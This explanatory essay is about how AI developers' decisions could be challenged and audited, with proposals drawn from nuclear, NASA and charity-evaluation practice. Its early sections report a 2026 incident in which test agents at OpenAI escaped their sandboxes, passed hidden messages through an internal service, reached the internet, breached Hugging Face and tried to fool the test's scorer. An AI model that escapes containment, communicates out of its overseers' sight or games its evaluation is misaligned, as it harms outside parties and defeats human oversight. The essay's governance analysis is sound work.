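# Outside challenge and independent audit of an AI developer's decisions

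## The decisions at issue and the people who check them

An AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models and decides when to release them and how people may use them. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors make most of these decisions themselves and publish reasons for some of them. Outside challenge and independent audit are two ways for other people to check those reasons. A challenger disputes a decision and asks for an answer. An auditor examines an organisation's claims and conduct against stated criteria, using evidence the public cannot see, and reports a conclusion. Auditors have long done this work in finance and aviation, but in AI the practice is new, and developers still mostly choose who examines them.

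### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that work through a task on their own, running commands as they go) broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well several models, chiefly an internal research model, could exploit security flaws. It ran the tests in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and left some safeguards off to see the models' full ability. This section focuses more on what people at OpenAI knew and decided beforehand than on how the agents got out. OpenAI described much of what they knew and decided in a technical report that August.

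By May 26, agents in training runs had started leaving one another notes in Artifactory, an internal service from which they fetched software packages, and some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team noticed both at about that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory, and responders then discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew of. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. By the end of July 8 the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production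 systems.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know of the message board or see what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI's responders had identified the board on June 27, eight days earlier. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, argues that the hack looks foreseeable and avoidable. Judging that claim requires knowing what the responders wrote down on June 27, who read it, and how anyone argued for the restart. OpenAI's account of June 27 gives the advice but not the reasons for it, and it points to the repairs to explain the restart.

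METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, then sent two staff members to investigate, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, sent its chief scientist. The three spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The investigators read from a set of about 1,300 transcripts and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing credits for their analysis.

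The terms of the engagement deserve as much attention as the findings. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13. The parties agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed it, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The list left out two topics from METR's earlier proposal for such investigations: how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. It also left out the quality of the safeguards, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned repairs. The questions therefore did not cover the advice of June 27, although it fell within the dates, and nobody had a mandate to ask why the tests resumed on July 7.

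OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information from the report before publication, but not the description of the engagement's scope and terms. The investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

In November OpenAI let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some internal systems and staff. OpenAI ties this step to its commitments under a White House accord (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). One of the groups, Apollo Research, has already made a similar complaint about scope, objecting that OpenAI treated its assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

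### Decisions that outsiders can dispute

Resuming a test is a small, quick decision. Most disputes with developers concern larger ones, of five kinds:

- Starting or continuing a training run. OpenAI stopped all training of the model behind the attack on July 25 and, by Not For Private Gain's account, restarted its largest training run on August 28. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put off its next large run until at least January 2027, EconoTimes reported.
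- Using a model inside the company. Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before its staff may use a newly trained frontier model for research. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack, so every decision about that model was of this kind or the one before.
- Releasing a model. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay. Not For Private Gain complains that the public does not know when or why.
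- Judging that a model has not crossed a risk threshold. Developers publish policies that tie safeguards to levels of ability, and a finding that a model falls short of a level leaves the stricter safeguards unused. When OpenAI's Astra model approached the "critical" level for cyber operations, the company paused some training and testing. The opposite finding would have paused nothing and given outsiders little to notice.
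- Changing a safety policy. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to test its models. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules, and there it writes only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy remains in force. But OpenAI risks penalties under California law for breaking the newer one, which Not For Private Gain takes as a reason to doubt the company's commitment to whatever the newer one leaves out.

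The public can see an AI developer's releases but rarely sees its other decisions as they happen. Some of them hardly look like decisions. On June 27, for example, the decision was to let something run.

### Evaluation, audit, challenge and red-teaming

People use these four words loosely, and a developer can truthfully report a great deal of one activity while nobody has attempted another.

An evaluator tests what a model can do or tends to do. ExploitGym, the evaluation that the agents were taking in July, has 898 tasks, each of which requires a model to attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. The score gives no information about the people running the test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about the Hugging Face incident: testing a finished model just before release could not have caught a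 problem that arose much earlier, and many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo wants the role it is arguing for, but the chronology supports its argument, since a model that OpenAI did not mean to release would never have reached a pre-release test.

Auditors examine whether an organisation's claims are true and whether it does what its own rules, or somebody else's, require. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "auditing" for rigorous work by third parties with "deep, secure access to non-public information". It says that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for the leading developers, but it counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. (Three of the paper's many authors work at METR.) *Auditing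 AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) says that "evaluation" or "assurance" is the more apt word when a product team checks its own product. The Hugging Face investigation is hard to classify. The investigators had non-public evidence and published a conclusion, as auditors do, but they studied the agents' conduct and had no criteria for judging the company's. I would call it an evaluation after the fact.

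A challenger asks whether a decision was right and wants an answer from the people who made it. Challengers don't need inside access, only something to dispute. In a September 2026 paper based on public documents, for example, the group Not For Private Gain asked what part the Safety and Security Committee had played in the decisions before the break-in. It also listed eight topics for OpenAI to cover in its first annual report on its mission. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to make that report public, but OpenAI can ignore the eight topics, which are the group's own proposal.

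In a red-team exercise, a group attacks a plan, claim or decision to expose its weaknesses. The established example is penetration testing, in which a company invites hackers to break into its own systems. Brundage and colleagues value it because testers look for failures that aren't on any checklist and chain small weaknesses together. AI researchers mostly use "red-teaming" for attacks on a model, but the method also works on decisions. If OpenAI had asked a few people on July 6 to show that restarting the tests was a mistake, they would have looked for another way out through the repaired service. One existed, but they might not have found it in time because the flaw was previously unknown.

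### Who picks the checker

Developers accept that they should not rely on their own judgement alone. OpenAI gives "additional protections against self-confirmation" as a reason for bringing in outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues describe the underlying conflict of interest, in which a developer pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its own systems are too risky to release. Using an outside assessor is an improvement because the assessor did not build the model and may have no stake in its release, but if the developer selects the assessor, its interests can still influence the choice.

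A developer that hires its own assessor can choose a lenient one, even if nobody is dishonest. If some assessors sincerely hold a relaxed view of a risk and others a strict one, the relaxed ones will tend to get more of the work. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

The developer can also narrow the scope, as the Hugging Face investigation illustrates. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, treats this discretion as normal. In its account of members' practice, it says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That criterion is sensible for testing a model, but it lets the developer judge which signals are meaningful, which is awkward when the developer's judgement is itself in question.

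A developer can also decline to renew an auditor's engagement. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose accounting frauds their auditors failed to stop, as warnings of what happens when auditors draw most of their revenue from a few large clients. METR and Redwood took no fee, so they avoided that pressure, but they still depended on OpenAI for access. Their visit was planned for two days and grew to six because OpenAI invited them back twice, and they reported that each return substantially deepened their understanding. OpenAI used its discretion well, and nothing in the published report, which lists its limitations at length, suggests that the investigators softened it in return. But another developer, or OpenAI under different circumstances, could have kept the visit to two days.

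A developer that chooses who checks its decisions can also choose to have no one check them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support a bill to license independent verifiers, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a little too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and had found the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation. The argument fits Anthropic better. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, and it found out only when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement.

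Developers have a serious case for choosing the outside investigators themselves, because they know the work and which outsiders can do it. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that internal teams understand their own systems well, while the field of outside assessors is still new. The Hugging Face material shows how much competence matters. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Less experienced people might have caught fewer. Secrecy matters too, because the transcripts recorded attacks on software and services that other companies run. Direct selection was also quick. The parties had an agreement on July 29, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

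All of this supports giving developers a say on who is competent and who can keep a secret. A developer could object to a candidate on either ground and leave the decision to someone else. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential acquirers and penetration testers under controlled terms. There is a much weaker case for also letting the developer set the dates, choose the questions and edit the result. A developer's knowledge of who reads transcripts well has no bearing on whether the advice of June 27 was worth asking about.

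### The order of the work

Anyone trying to establish why OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7 would need several things, most of them in place before an auditor arrived. The developer would have to keep a decision record, a dated document stating what it decided, who made the decision, the evidence and reasons for it, and what would have changed it. It would also need a standing challenge, a permanent procedure by which anyone can dispute a decision and must receive a reasoned answer. Staff who noticed the signs in May, and outsiders who reported on them, would need protection from retaliation, meaning any penalty for speaking up, from dismissal to lost access.

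Laws and pledges determine what outside checks a developer must allow. Within those limits, someone has to appoint an independent auditor who has no stake in the result and whose appointment, pay and removal the developer does not control. The auditor needs access to systems, records and staff to test whether the stated reasons for a decision were the actual ones. Red-team exercises test the leaders' judgement before the next real emergency. Finally, the auditor publishes the findings, and the developer has to answer them.

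## Publishing decisions and inviting outsiders to challenge them

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, lets its staff formally dispute its decisions only after it has stated its position in a signed and dated document. The NRC (2023) sets this condition in its directive on differing professional opinions and asks each filer to say where to find the position. Someone who wanted to dispute OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on July 7 could cite only the account the company wrote weeks later.

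### What goes into a decision record

A decision record has to be short, or people under pressure won't fill it in. Nine fields cover most of what a challenger would want to know:

| Field | What the developer writes | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What will happen, to which model, from what date | Everything |
| Decider | Who had the authority, and whom they consulted | Roles, but not the names of junior staff |
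| Rule | The policy threshold or law that applies | Everything |
| Evidence | The tests and reports the decider had read, with dates | Methods, sample sizes and results, but no instructions an attacker could use |
| Reasons | Why the evidence supports the decision, and which alternatives the decider rejected | Everything except security details |
| Disagreement | Objections from staff or outside assessors, and the reply | The substance, without names |
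| Reversal conditions | Findings that would have changed the decision, or would now end it | Nearly everything |
| Expiry | The date or event that triggers a fresh look | Everything |
| Withheld | What the public version leaves out, and why | A general description |

The reversal conditions probably matter most. Suppose that on July 7 someone at OpenAI had written, "We will stop the tests again if agents regain access to the internet." The agents regained it by the end of July 8. Staff would still have had to detect the breach, but they would have had a specific event to watch for and a response already decided. The expiry field follows an idea from Brundage and colleagues, who want audit findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop holding.

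A developer can publish the record of a release on the day of the release. Records about training runs and internal use are harder to publish immediately because competitors can learn from them what is coming, so a delay of some months seems reasonable. To show that nobody rewrote the record in the meantime, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it on the day of the decision. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file would produce a different code. An auditor can then treat the full record as evidence of what the developer thought at the time.

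People write less candidly when they expect strangers to read the result, and a company's lawyers will want to edit anything a court might see. Keeping the full record separate from the public version helps, but a court can still order the company to hand over the full record. Keeping no record is worse, though, because the company then reconstructs its reasons after it knows how things turned out.

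Here is the public version of an invented record for a release decision:

- Decision: release Model M to all customers on March 3 with standard safeguards.
- Decider: the chief executive, on the advice of the safety committee.
- Rule: company policy calls for stricter safeguards if a model raises novices' success at a hazardous laboratory task by 10 percentage points or more.
- Evidence: a trial with 120 novices. Of the 60 who had the model's help, 15 succeeded (25 percent). Of the 60 who worked without it, 12 succeeded (20 percent).
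- Reasons: the rise of 5 points is below the threshold.
- Disagreement: a safety researcher wanted a larger trial. The committee replied that this would delay the release by six weeks.
- Reversal conditions: a rise of 10 points or more in this trial or a later one.
- Expiry: September 3, or any update that improves the model's biology scores.
- Withheld: the details of the task, which could help an attacker.

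An outsider who knows some statistics could challenge this decision the same day. With 60 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 20. The trial therefore can't show that the model is below the threshold. If the measured rise stayed at 5 points, the company would need about 530 novices in each group to rule out a rise of 10. The company may still have good grounds for the release, but it hasn't stated them.

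### Who may file

The best-documented precedents for a standing challenge each have only some of its features. The NRC's procedure is permanent and ends in a reasoned answer, but only employees and contractors can use it. NASA's is also internal. GiveWell, which recommends charities using cost-effectiveness estimates, opened its 2022 Change Our Mind contest to the public but accepted entries for only eight weeks.

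No leading AI developer appears to run a standing challenge. Developers pay outsiders to report security bugs and ways around a model's safeguards, but someone who thinks a release was a mistake has nowhere comparable to send the argument. OpenAI came closest with gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve, and invited outside assessors to criticise its methods over several weeks. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company changed the procedure in response. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it declined the rest. A standing challenge should always produce published reasons for declining advice. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and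 what they reviewed, and under its standard terms assessors need its approval for what they publish.

A developer that invites challengers gets people who understand the subject, can show them confidential material, and receives a manageable number of comments. But GiveWell's experience is a good argument for accepting criticism from anyone. Its 2022 contest drew entries from health economists and people in unrelated fields, and from both students and experienced professionals. The most consequential criticism that year came before the contest existed. In July, three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing, objected that GiveWell treated the economic benefits of deworming children as constant over time, when the evidence suggested that they fade. *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* describes the institute's calculation that allowing for the fading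 shrank the total economic benefit by 60 percent. GiveWell expected to cut its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness by 10 to 30 percent, and thought the point would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. Nobody had asked for the criticism, so a procedure for invited reviewers would not have produced it.

Whether to accept anonymous challenges is harder to settle. People who work for a developer, its suppliers or its customers may know the most and risk the most by speaking up, but a reviewer can't question an unknown author, and anonymity makes it easy for one person to file many times. The NRC has a sensible compromise. It does not accept fully anonymous filings into the procedure, but a manager can file on someone's behalf and relay messages without revealing their identity. An AI developer would need an intermediary outside the company, because few employees would trust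 a manager to keep their identity secret. It would also have to formally protect people who file from retaliation.

### What counts as a challenge

The NRC's filing form makes a good template. A filer summarises the position in dispute, explains the disagreement, describes what could happen if the agency does not change course, and proposes an alternative. The filer also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. GiveWell added a requirement that each entry propose a change that could make a real difference to the result. For a developer, that would mean a change to the decision, its conditions or its safeguards.

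These requirements exclude bug reports, personnel complaints and general opposition to building powerful AI. The last exclusion will annoy some people, and they may be right that powerful AI shouldn't be built. But a company can't usefully respond to a demand to stop through a procedure for examining particular decisions, and legislatures are a better place for that argument.

Campaigners will use the procedure regardless. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the agency's interim administrator a letter of formal dissent, warning against "rapid and wasteful changes" from the White House, the aviation magazine Flying reported. NASA had built its process for disputes over engineering and safety, but its definition of formal dissent covers any decision that a person judges to be against NASA's interests and important enough to raise with higher management, so the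 signatories had a case for using it. A developer can handle such filings by ignoring the motive and the number of signatures and answering each distinct claim once. The NRC tells its review panels to disregard a filer's motives and qualifications. This rule also protects the developer's critics, since a company under attack will be tempted to discredit them instead of addressing their argument.

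Outsiders will also make mistakes because they lack confidential facts. Even at GiveWell, which publishes its spreadsheets, some entrants proposed changes that closely resembled what GiveWell was already doing, because the relevant calculation was in a separate file or had a confusing label. GiveWell treated this as a fault in its own presentation. AI developers disclose far less than GiveWell does. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened its negative findings.

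A developer should accept conditional challenges, such as "If the trial had only 60 people in each group, it could not support the conclusion." When the developer rejects a challenge because of an unpublished fact, it should publish the fact or let an outside reviewer confirm it. Otherwise, it could dismiss any challenge, even a correct one, by saying that the challenger doesn't know what it knows.

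### Screening

An open procedure may attract far more submissions than anyone can examine properly. Suppose that in a hypothetical year, 20 of 500 submissions are valid. A screener reads each one briefly and passes 80 percent of the valid submissions and 10 percent of the invalid ones. That sends 64 to full review, 16 of them valid and 48 invalid. The screener rejects the other 436, including 4 valid challenges.

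A developer can test its screener better by adding challenges it already knows to be valid to the submissions, and counting how many get through, than by having a second person re-read some of the rejections. A random tenth of the rejections is about 44 files, and the chance that they include any of the 4 lost challenges is only about a third. A developer that finds none in that sample has therefore learned very little about its screener.

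Appeals find valid challenges that were wrongly rejected more efficiently, because the filers do some of the sorting. If 3 of the 4 people with valid challenges appeal their rejection, and so do a quarter of the other 432, the second reader gets 111 appeals, of which 3 are valid. That is one in 37, compared with one in 109 in the whole rejected pile. This advantage depends on people with good arguments appealing more often than people with bad ones, which seems likely. The appeal must also go to a different screener, preferably one with a different background, because someone with the same blind spots would reject the same challenges again.

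If screening a submission takes 20 minutes and a full review takes two working days (16 hours), the developer spends about 170 hours on screening and 1,020 on full reviews, 770 of them on submissions that turn out to be invalid. If the screener took twice as long over each submission and halved the share of invalid ones that got through, screening would take about 170 more hours and full reviews about 380 fewer. Companies tend to give this kind of sorting to junior staff, but on these numbers they should give it to experienced people and let them take their time.

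Machine-written submissions could overwhelm reviewers. If the total rose to 5,000 with the same 20 valid challenges, the same screener would send 498 invalid ones to full review, or about 8,000 hours of work. Limits on filings per person, a small refundable deposit (with exemptions for people who can't afford it) and merging duplicates would help more than a ban on AI-written text. A ban would be hard to enforce and would exclude some good challenges, since today's models can find real errors in a statistical argument. The developer can also use AI models to group similar submissions, but its own model shouldn't make the final decision to reject a challenge, particularly one about that model.

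The NRC has changed its view of how much effort each filing deserves. Its 2018 internal review collected more than 400 concerns about its two formal channels for disagreement, differing professional opinions (for settled positions) and non-concurrence (for drafts still under staff review). Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, found that people who filed worried mostly about whether the process was effective, while the managers who decided worried mostly about how much work it took. Senior managers largely agreed that the NRC could satisfy both groups by keeping entry as open as before and matching the effort to the importance of the issue. For example, a repeated complaint with no new information might get a short written answer, and a simpler issue might get one reviewer instead of three.

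### Who judges, and by when

At the NRC, a panel of three in-house experts normally reviews a differing professional opinion. One comes from a list the filer may supply. The chair is senior and normally from a different office, and no member should have authority over the filer. The panel first agrees with the filer on a written summary of the issues, which keeps it from answering an easier question than the one the filer asked. It then reports to a decision-maker, usually the director of the office that issued the disputed document. The decision-maker may reject the panel's advice but must explain the decision.

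NASA sends disputes up a separate chain of command. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew, the accident investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, safety and health, which it appoints and funds separately from the projects they oversee (NASA, 2023). An engineer who disputes a decision takes the matter to one of them. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the procedure at NASA's Goddard centre. The two sides first agree on the details of their disagreement. Each then sets out the risks as it sees them and identifies the points in dispute, and a manager decides. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the head of NASA.

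The same presentation describes "churn", the engineers' term for what happens when people avoid the formal route. Most often, a project has accepted a risk and strong disagreement continues to distract everyone, but nobody has filed a dissent to force a resolution. Part of the purpose of Goddard's dissent procedure is to end such arguments, although managers sometimes fear that a challenge procedure will prolong them.

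Inside judges know the systems, can read everything and understand what a change would cost. But they work for the same company as the decider, and that company may lose a great deal of money if a release is delayed. Outside judges avoid that conflict, but they need access and time to learn, and they can't take responsibility for running the company. A mixed panel could keep most of the advantages of both. One member would come from the developer's staff but not from the team that made the decision, and another from a list supplied by the challenger. The chair would be an outsider chosen by someone other than the developer. The panel would publish a finding, but the developer's executives would still decide. If they went against the panel, they would have to explain why in writing. Harrison found this rule in use at the US Food and Drug Administration's centre for drug evaluation.

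In 2023 the NRC aimed to decide a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, about 27 weeks, and it often took longer. That can be too slow when the disputed decision applies only for a short time. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant, for example, one of a reactor's two emergency generators exploded during a test, and the plant's licence allowed the reactor to run for only 10 days with the other one. The owner asked to extend this to 21 days and then to 62. The NRC approved both requests, and staff filed opinions against the approvals, according to *NRC’s Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017). Under a 27-week target, an answer could easily arrive months after the reactor had stopped relying on the permission.

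In March 2026 the NRC cut its target to between 11 and 21 business days, depending on the issue's safety significance. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency now checks for repeats first and lets the assigned staff drop their other work until they finish. In two pilots the NRC took an average of 7.5 business days. But both pilots concerned draft documents, for which the previous norm was 59 days, so they don't show that the agency can review a settled and complicated decision in a month. The change also followed an act of Congress and an executive order that pressed the agency to work faster. With about ten formal disagreements a year or fewer, the agency can probably give each one full attention. A later assessment will have to establish whether the reviews remain as thorough.

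A developer could adopt similar limits of 10 business days for screening and 21 for a reasoned answer, but these would be far too slow for some decisions. The agents at OpenAI, for example, began compromising Hugging Face's systems four days after the restart. When a challenge claims immediate danger, someone with authority to stop the activity should reply within a day or two on whether it will continue during the review. That person should be free to let it continue, because an automatic pause for every challenge would let anyone halt a company by filing one, but should have to give a written reason. The NRC has a comparable rule for drafts, under which a manager needs a "compelling reason" to sign before the review of an objection is complete.

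### Publication and appeal

Answers need to be public, both for accountability and so that other people can see whether someone has already raised their point. This reduces repeats and lets them judge whether the answer addresses it. The NRC publishes summaries of its decisions when the filer agrees, and considers releasing the full case file after removing sensitive material. According to Harrison, the Food and Drug Administration's staff survey results improved after it made differing opinions much more visible.

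A developer should publish each accepted challenge with its answer, plus a running count of submissions received, screened out, answered late and upheld. It should sort outcomes into more than two categories, because a company may keep its decision but correct its reasons, or accept a criticism and conclude that it would have made the same decision anyway. GiveWell did this well, and it gave reasons for its answers so that readers could disagree with them. One winning entry, on water treatment, argued among other things that GiveWell should include a particular study in its analysis of child deaths. GiveWell declined, explaining that the study's implied effect seemed implausibly large and conflicted with its other best evidence. It agreed to reconsider its statistical method and admitted a likely arithmetical error.

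An NRC employee has 15 business days to appeal, normally to the agency's top career official, and can raise only the issues in the original filing. In 2023 the target for completing an appeal was 77 business days. Contractors can file an opinion but, oddly, can't appeal. For an AI developer, the natural place for an appeal is a board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, since the board can overrule the executives who made the decision. The screening example suggests keeping these appeals separate from appeals against rejection at the first reading, which need a second screener but rarely a director.

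### Paying for good challenges

GiveWell received 49 entries and paid for all of them. It awarded two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000 and 39 participation prizes of $500, a total of $99,500, and gave a further $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for the deworming critique. The participation prizes worked because every entry met the criteria. Offering $500 to everyone who fills in a form would encourage people to generate entries with a language model. A developer facing the 500 submissions in the screening example would do better to pay only for challenges that a panel upholds. At $5,000 each, the 16 valid ones that reached review would cost $80,000 if the panel recognised them all, which a leading developer could easily afford.

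The developer should fix the payment amounts in advance and let the panel decide who receives them. If the developer decides which criticisms deserve money, challengers will learn to write the kind it likes. Payment should also depend on whether the challenger was right about the reasoning, not on whether the developer reversed its decision, because a good criticism may arrive after a release that nobody can undo.

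Prizes let people choose what to examine, so they may all choose the famous decision and ignore the dull one. ERROR, a programme based at the University of Bern, avoids this problem by selecting published scientific papers, with their authors' consent, and paying a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check each one. Reviewers also earn a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for finding errors, with the largest bonuses for errors serious enough to justify retraction. Because reviewers are paid even if they find nothing, they are less tempted to exaggerate small errors. A developer could likewise pay for a close reading of a few randomly chosen decision records each quarter, alongside its prizes for open submissions. It should drop the consent requirement, which suits a volunteer scheme for scientists but would let a company's executives exempt the decisions they least wanted anyone to read.

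### What the existing procedures have changed

GiveWell's contest led to corrections but no reversals. One of its researchers read all 49 entries and extracted 100 suggestions to follow up. Soon after the contest, GiveWell expected the water-treatment entry to change its estimate for one programme by very roughly 5 to 10 percent. It thought the entries might shift money between programmes but would probably not add or remove any charity from its recommended list. It still judged the contest worth doing. The result also gives donors some reassurance, because many motivated critics looked for large errors and mostly found moderate ones. AI developers might fare worse in such a contest, because they have published much less of their reasoning and have less practice defending it.

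The NRC's record is longer but harder to interpret. Between 2004 and late 2014, its staff filed 28 differing professional opinions, and the agency decided 24 of them, according to the NRC (2014). The agency surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there, and nine responded. All nine said management had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. These results are favorable, but the survey excluded filers who had left the agency, including any who left in frustration. The NRC also did not report how many of the 24 decisions favored the filer. Harrison found that NASA measured its process only through questions in staff surveys.

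Counting filings doesn't solve the problem because, Harrison argues, the number can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. He describes two failures that matter: a person with a correct objection decides not to raise it, or raises it and the process fails to act on it. An agency can investigate the second by re-examining old cases, but the first leaves no file, so the NRC has had to ask its staff about it.

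In survey figures the NRC published in 2014, only 15 percent of employees said they would be unwilling to use the process, but 18 percent thought using it could harm their careers and another 46 percent weren't sure. A later internal study, released in the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceptions of reprisal may stop staff from raising concerns, although the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive.

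Dave Lochbaum, then at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, read the same study more harshly. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) points to a 2015 survey in which only 68 percent of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Lochbaum also obtained a page that the NRC had redacted, which showed that every filer who answered a 2016 survey reported negative consequences, though he warns that "every filer" may have been one person. The staff-wide figure is firmer evidence, and it comes from an agency that has had a formal procedure for decades, gives awards to some people who use it, and forbids reprisals against them.

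## Protecting challengers and auditors from retaliation

People who challenge an AI developer can face retaliation, and what they can lose depends on their role. An employee can lose a job and shares worth millions of dollars. An outside critic can receive a subpoena or lose the account needed to test a model. An auditor can lose access or the next contract. So a rule written for employees does little to protect critics and auditors.

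### What happens to people who report

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought about 17 percent of the cases to light, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 percent). The employees whose names were known had serious and mostly well-founded complaints, yet 82 percent of them said they had been forced out or given significantly different duties. The sample includes only frauds that somebody exposed, and the employees were describing their own treatment, so the figure doesn't measure the risk of retaliation for a typical report.

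Surveys cover more ordinary cases. In a 2020 survey by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, 79 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said they experienced retaliation, up from 44 percent in 2017. Actual retaliation probably did not almost double in three years, so some of the rise may reflect how people understood the question. But even a 44 percent rate would give a sensible person reason to hesitate before reporting misconduct.

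Companies also lose when people hesitate to report problems. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million internal reports from American public companies, using records from a firm that runs their hotlines. Companies with one standard deviation more reports than average had about 7 percent fewer lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 percent less in settlements. The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since good managers may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, but it is evidence against treating few reports as a good sign.

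### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang co-led the company's programme on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed the White House accord, which commits developers to working with outside evaluators.

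OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). On October 9, it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not identify the information or the policies.

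Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, traces the investigation to a September article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article described a design that improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, and its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research scientist who had investigated the Hugging Face incident alongside METR. Some of the chats had disappearing messages turned on.

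The researchers gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they were the source of the article and point out that it damaged their own work, which aimed at an agreement between companies to limit such designs. The rest of their defence differs from person to person:

- Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, Chan reported, and got no further details. He replies that talking to METR was his job.
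- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
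- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

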